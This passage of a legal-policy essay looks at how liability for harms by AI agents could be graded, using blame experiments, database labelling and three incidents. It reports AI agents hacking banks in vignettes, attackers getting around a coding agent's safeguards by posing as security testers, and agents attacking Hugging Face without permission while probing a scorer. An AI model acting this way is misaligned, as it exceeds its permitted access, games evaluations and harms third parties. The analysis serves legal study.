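For example, a detailed autonomy scale, with instructions for every point, might cost $20 million to develop and $20,000 to apply in each case. A law that told courts to consider "the degree of autonomy" might cost $2 million to develop and $120,000 to apply. The detailed scale becomes cheaper after 180 cases:

($20,000,000 − $2,000,000) ÷ ($120,000 − $20,000) = 180

If changes in agents meant rewriting the scale every two years at the same cost, it would need 180 cases each time. There may be too few lawsuits over AI agents today to reach that number, but there could be thousands of incident reports or safety assessments.

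Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates the question of when a law's content is decided from how detailed that content is. Lawmakers can set out a fine-grained scale in advance, or leave a simple yes-or-no question to a judge. Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, likewise treats the distinction between rules and standards as separate from the one between "smooth" and "bumpy" laws. A small change in conduct makes a small difference to the legal result under a smooth law, but can make a huge difference under a bumpy one. Four familiar laws show that the two distinctions are independent.

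| | Lawmakers set the content in advance | A court sets the content afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bumpy | One fixed fine for any speeding | Full damages for any lack of reasonable care |
| Smooth | A fine that rises with each mile per hour over the limit | Damages divided by percentage of fault |

Grading therefore need not make the law vague. The vagueness comes from leaving the scale for a court to define after the event.

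Adam Kolber introduced the terms "smooth" and "bumpy" in *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014). He mainly objects that cut-offs treat nearly identical cases very differently. A developer that falls just short of reasonable care may owe $10 million, while a competitor that spent slightly more on testing owes nothing. In *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2020), he argues that badly placed lines would do less harm under smoother laws, which would also fit the best theories of law better. He also criticises scholars who argue about how to classify conduct without saying what should follow from the classification. Arguments over whether the Hugging Face attack was "really" a malfunction often have this fault. The label might determine a fine, a duty to report or nothing at all, and a definition that is sensible for one purpose may be bad for another.

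The bump in negligence law is useful, however, because it gives a developer a strong reason to reach the required level of care.

### Why crimes still need a line

Criminal law needs at least one cut-off, because people must be able to find out in advance whether an act is a crime. Lawyers call this fair notice, and American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague to give it. If it were an offence to instruct an AI agent "with a significant degree of recklessness", someone who typed "make money by Friday, whatever it takes" could not know whether that was a crime until a jury decided. An offence of letting an agent log in to other people's accounts without their permission would be much clearer.

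A civil court can order someone to pay part of a loss, such as 20%, but a criminal court must either convict or acquit. People who are convicted can lose their liberty and their job, so drawing the line for liability in the wrong place does more harm than in a civil case. Eisenberg's *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* lists predictability, fairness and proportionality among the values of the law, and observes that a tiny change in harm or culpability can still change a punishment drastically.

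Legislators can reduce this conflict by grading the penalty above the line. Kolber argues that under the leading theories of punishment, a little more guilt should bring a little more punishment. A user who barely commits the offence could then pay a small fine, and one who plans a large theft could go to prison. Both would know beforehand that they were breaking the law.

### How people judged the bank story

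Carro and Lagnado tested how people judge the money-making agent. They recruited adults online in Britain and the United States whose first language was English, and each participant read one version of the story. Participants rated the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party. The two parties' ratings did not have to add up to 100.

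In a first study, 50 people read the version in which the user only asks the AI to "generate money quickly". On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. Of their explanations, 26% mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned breaking a norm.

The main study compared three levels of AI agency. Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159 people, but the three groups they analysed add up to 162. The average ratings were as follows.

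| Version (level of AI agency) | Causality: user | Causality: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking (low) | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user only asks for money (medium) | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI pursues its own goal (high) | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The user's blame falls by about 37 points between the low and medium versions, and by less than one point between medium and high. None of the differences between medium and high, including those for foreseeability, was statistically significant.

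In the last version, the user gave the AI no order. He only told it about his political projects and said he wanted funds for a campaign. Participants still gave him a surprisingly high blame rating of 49 out of 100. If courts followed these ratings, someone could owe damages for mentioning a plan to a chatbot.

### Whether people grade or switch

On average, the participants' judgments seem to have changed abruptly rather than gradually. They depended heavily on whether the user or the AI had chosen the crime, and hardly at all on who had chosen the goal. If jurors judge the same way, a ten-point scale of autonomy would be more precise than their judgments.

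This evidence is limited. The study's three stories cannot show what happens at every point between them. With just over 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten points. Each person also read only one version, and people who compare cases side by side may grade them more finely. Judges can compare cases this way, but jurors usually see only one.

The spread of the answers is a more serious problem for grading. The standard deviation of the user's blame, a measure of how widely the ratings varied, was 23 points in the low version, 31 in the medium and 35 in the high. Picking numbers from 0 to 100 at random would have given about 29. Participants agreed fairly well about a user who ordered a crime but disagreed widely about one who merely asked for money. The average of 50 therefore does not mean that most of them thought he was half to blame.

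These people had no training and no instructions on what a 30 or a 70 meant, and a good scale would provide both. But they disagreed much more about the user who only asked for money than about the one who ordered the theft. The request for money is the harder case to call misuse or malfunction, and it is where a graded scale is supposed to help most.

### Adding a developer

Carro and Lagnado recruited another 160 people for a study that added the developer to the story. In the low version, the developer had released the AI despite its own test results. In the medium version, it had not tested the AI sufficiently, and the user went grocery shopping while the AI was running. The average blame ratings were:

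| Version | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The user only asks for money | 36 | 68 | 82 |

In the medium version, the user's blame rating was about 13 points lower than in the study without a developer, even though his shopping trip was a new reason to blame him. His causality rating fell from 51 to 38. The AI's ratings did not change significantly. A user who ordered the hacking got about the same blame in both studies.

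Participants blamed the developer similarly in both versions, although the law usually treats knowingly releasing a dangerous system as worse than failing to test it. The user's conduct also differed between the versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's conduct. Still, the result is some evidence against the fear that an autonomous system distracts people from the company behind it. When the AI chose the crime itself, participants blamed the developer more than they blamed the AI.

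If a court divided the damages in proportion to these ratings, leaving out the AI because it cannot pay, the developer would owe 47% in the low version and 69% in the medium one. Participants were not asked to divide money. Even 47% is much more than courts such as Louisiana's expected juries to assign to a careless party when the other party had committed a deliberate crime.

Carro and Lagnado also found that irrelevant features of a story can change the scores:

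- Who makes the choice: when the roles were reversed and a human decided to hack the banks after a vague instruction from an AI, he got 94 for blame. The AI that made the same decision got 74.
- How the story describes the system: another group read that the AI consisted of a language model, which planned the theft, and a tool, which carried it out. The blame for a user who only asked for money was 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single system.

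A user's lawyer could easily exploit the second result by describing the agent as a model, a planner, a memory and a browser, in the hope that each part listed would reduce the client's share of responsibility. Anyone designing a scale for courts would need to standardise the case description as well as the scores.

### Labels in databases

Sorting cases into categories has consistency problems too. The AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues published at MIT in 2024, collects 777 risk descriptions from 43 documents. The team coded each one by whether a human or an AI system caused the risk and whether the harm was intentional. They coded about 35% as intentional and 37% as unintentional, and more than a quarter fitted neither category. About 15% fitted neither "human" nor "AI" as the cause.

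These are descriptions of possible harm, not real incidents, and many probably fitted neither value because the original document was vague. An investigator with logs and witnesses could settle some of them, but a law with only two categories would still force such cases into one or the other.

Agreement rates for such labels need careful reading. Imagine that two officials independently label 100 incidents as misuse or malfunction and agree on 80. This sounds good, but if each of them labels 80% of incidents as misuse, they would agree on 68 by chance alone. Statisticians often correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

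(0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

If each official had used both labels equally often, chance agreement would have been only 50% and kappa would have been 0.6. On a ten-point scale, exact agreement would almost certainly be rarer than with two labels. A disagreement between 6 and 7 matters less if payments rise gradually, because it changes the payment only slightly, but it matters as much as a disagreement between two labels if the law puts a threshold at 7.

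### Three incidents on four scales

Real incidents are harder to score than short stories. Good test cases include the Hugging Face attack, *Raine v. OpenAI*, and an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. According to Anthropic, hackers working for the Chinese state used its coding agent against companies and government agencies. The agent did most of the technical work, and the hackers made a few important decisions. They got around the agent's safeguards partly by pretending to be doing legitimate security tests.

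For each incident, the table gives the range of scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, that a careful person could defend. The ranges are illustrative, and those for *Raine* depend partly on allegations that no court has decided.

| Dimension | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face attack | *Raine* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of the system | 5–9 | 7–10 | 1–5 |
| Human intent to cause the harm | 10 | 0–3 | 0–8 |
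| Foreseeability for the developer | 5–9 | 4–10 | 3–10 |
| Quality of the safeguards | 4–7 | 1–4 | 3–7 |

The autonomy score for the espionage campaign depends on what the scorer counts. The agent carried out most of the steps, which suggests a 9, but the hackers chose the targets and kept control of the main decisions, which suggests a 5. How to score the safeguards is also debatable, because the hackers fooled the model but Anthropic detected the campaign.

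The agents that attacked Hugging Face chose their target and cooperated for days without permission, so a 10 for autonomy is easy to defend. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, would probably give a lower score. He argues that human choices defined the episode and that the system never abandoned its assigned objective, so saying it "went rogue" misplaces accountability. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, which fits both views. They were still trying to pass the test, but nobody had asked them to investigate how OpenAI scored it.

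The safeguards score is low because OpenAI had switched off its filters and the isolated environment failed. Feng and colleagues suggest that careful development of level 5 agents may be justified in a closed environment, but this case shows how much that depends on the environment staying closed.

*Raine* has the widest ranges of scores. ChatGPT replied to Adam Raine's messages and took no action outside the conversation, which is near the bottom of most autonomy scales, but his parents' allegation that it encouraged him is a reason to score it higher. A scale designed for criminals would score his intent at 0 because he meant no harm to anyone else, but a scale that included self-harm might score it at 8. On foreseeability, OpenAI calls the use unforeseeable, although its own policies forbid it. On safeguards, the company can cite more than 100 referrals to help, and the parents can cite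 the allegedly shortened safety tests.

A simple formula shows how much money depends on these disagreements. Let A be autonomy, H human intent, F foreseeability and S safeguards, and let each count equally:

developer's share = (A + (10 − H) + F + (10 − S)) ÷ 40

| Incident | Lowest share | Highest share | Difference on a $1 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | 33% | 60% | $275,000 |
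| Hugging Face attack | 60% | 98% | $375,000 |
| *Raine* | 23% | 80% | $575,000 |

These are the extremes, where every disagreement favours the same side, but opposing lawyers would argue for exactly those scores. California does not have the 50 per cent rule, but in a state that does, the plaintiffs in *Raine* could recover either 80 per cent of the damages or nothing, depending on which end of the range the court accepted.

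Under this formula, Anthropic would gain by stressing the hackers' control, and OpenAI would gain in *Raine* by describing ChatGPT as a passive tool. If the law instead treated autonomy as a reason to excuse developers, both companies would have reason to emphasise their systems' autonomy. California has partly ruled out that argument by barring the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Such incentives are weaker when developers assess capabilities and propensities under the EU's Code of Practice, because they do so before release and no victim's compensation depends on the result.

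The Hugging Face attack also shows a flaw in the formula. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so a higher score for its own staff's intent would lower its share of the loss. If that share were 60%, Hugging Face would bear the other 40%, even though it did not start the attack. A court should therefore identify everyone who was at fault before it uses any scale to divide the loss between them.

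Autonomy is probably the easiest of the four dimensions to score consistently, if lawmakers define it by facts in a log rather than by general impression. An investigator can check how many of the agent's steps a person approved, how long it ran unattended, and whether it could move money without permission. Two investigators with the same complete log should reach similar answers. Foreseeability and the quality of safeguards cannot be counted this way, and the parties in all three incidents could easily disagree about them. Before putting any of these scales into a statute, a legislature could have fifty judges independently score the same ten case files, which would cost far less than a single large lawsuit.
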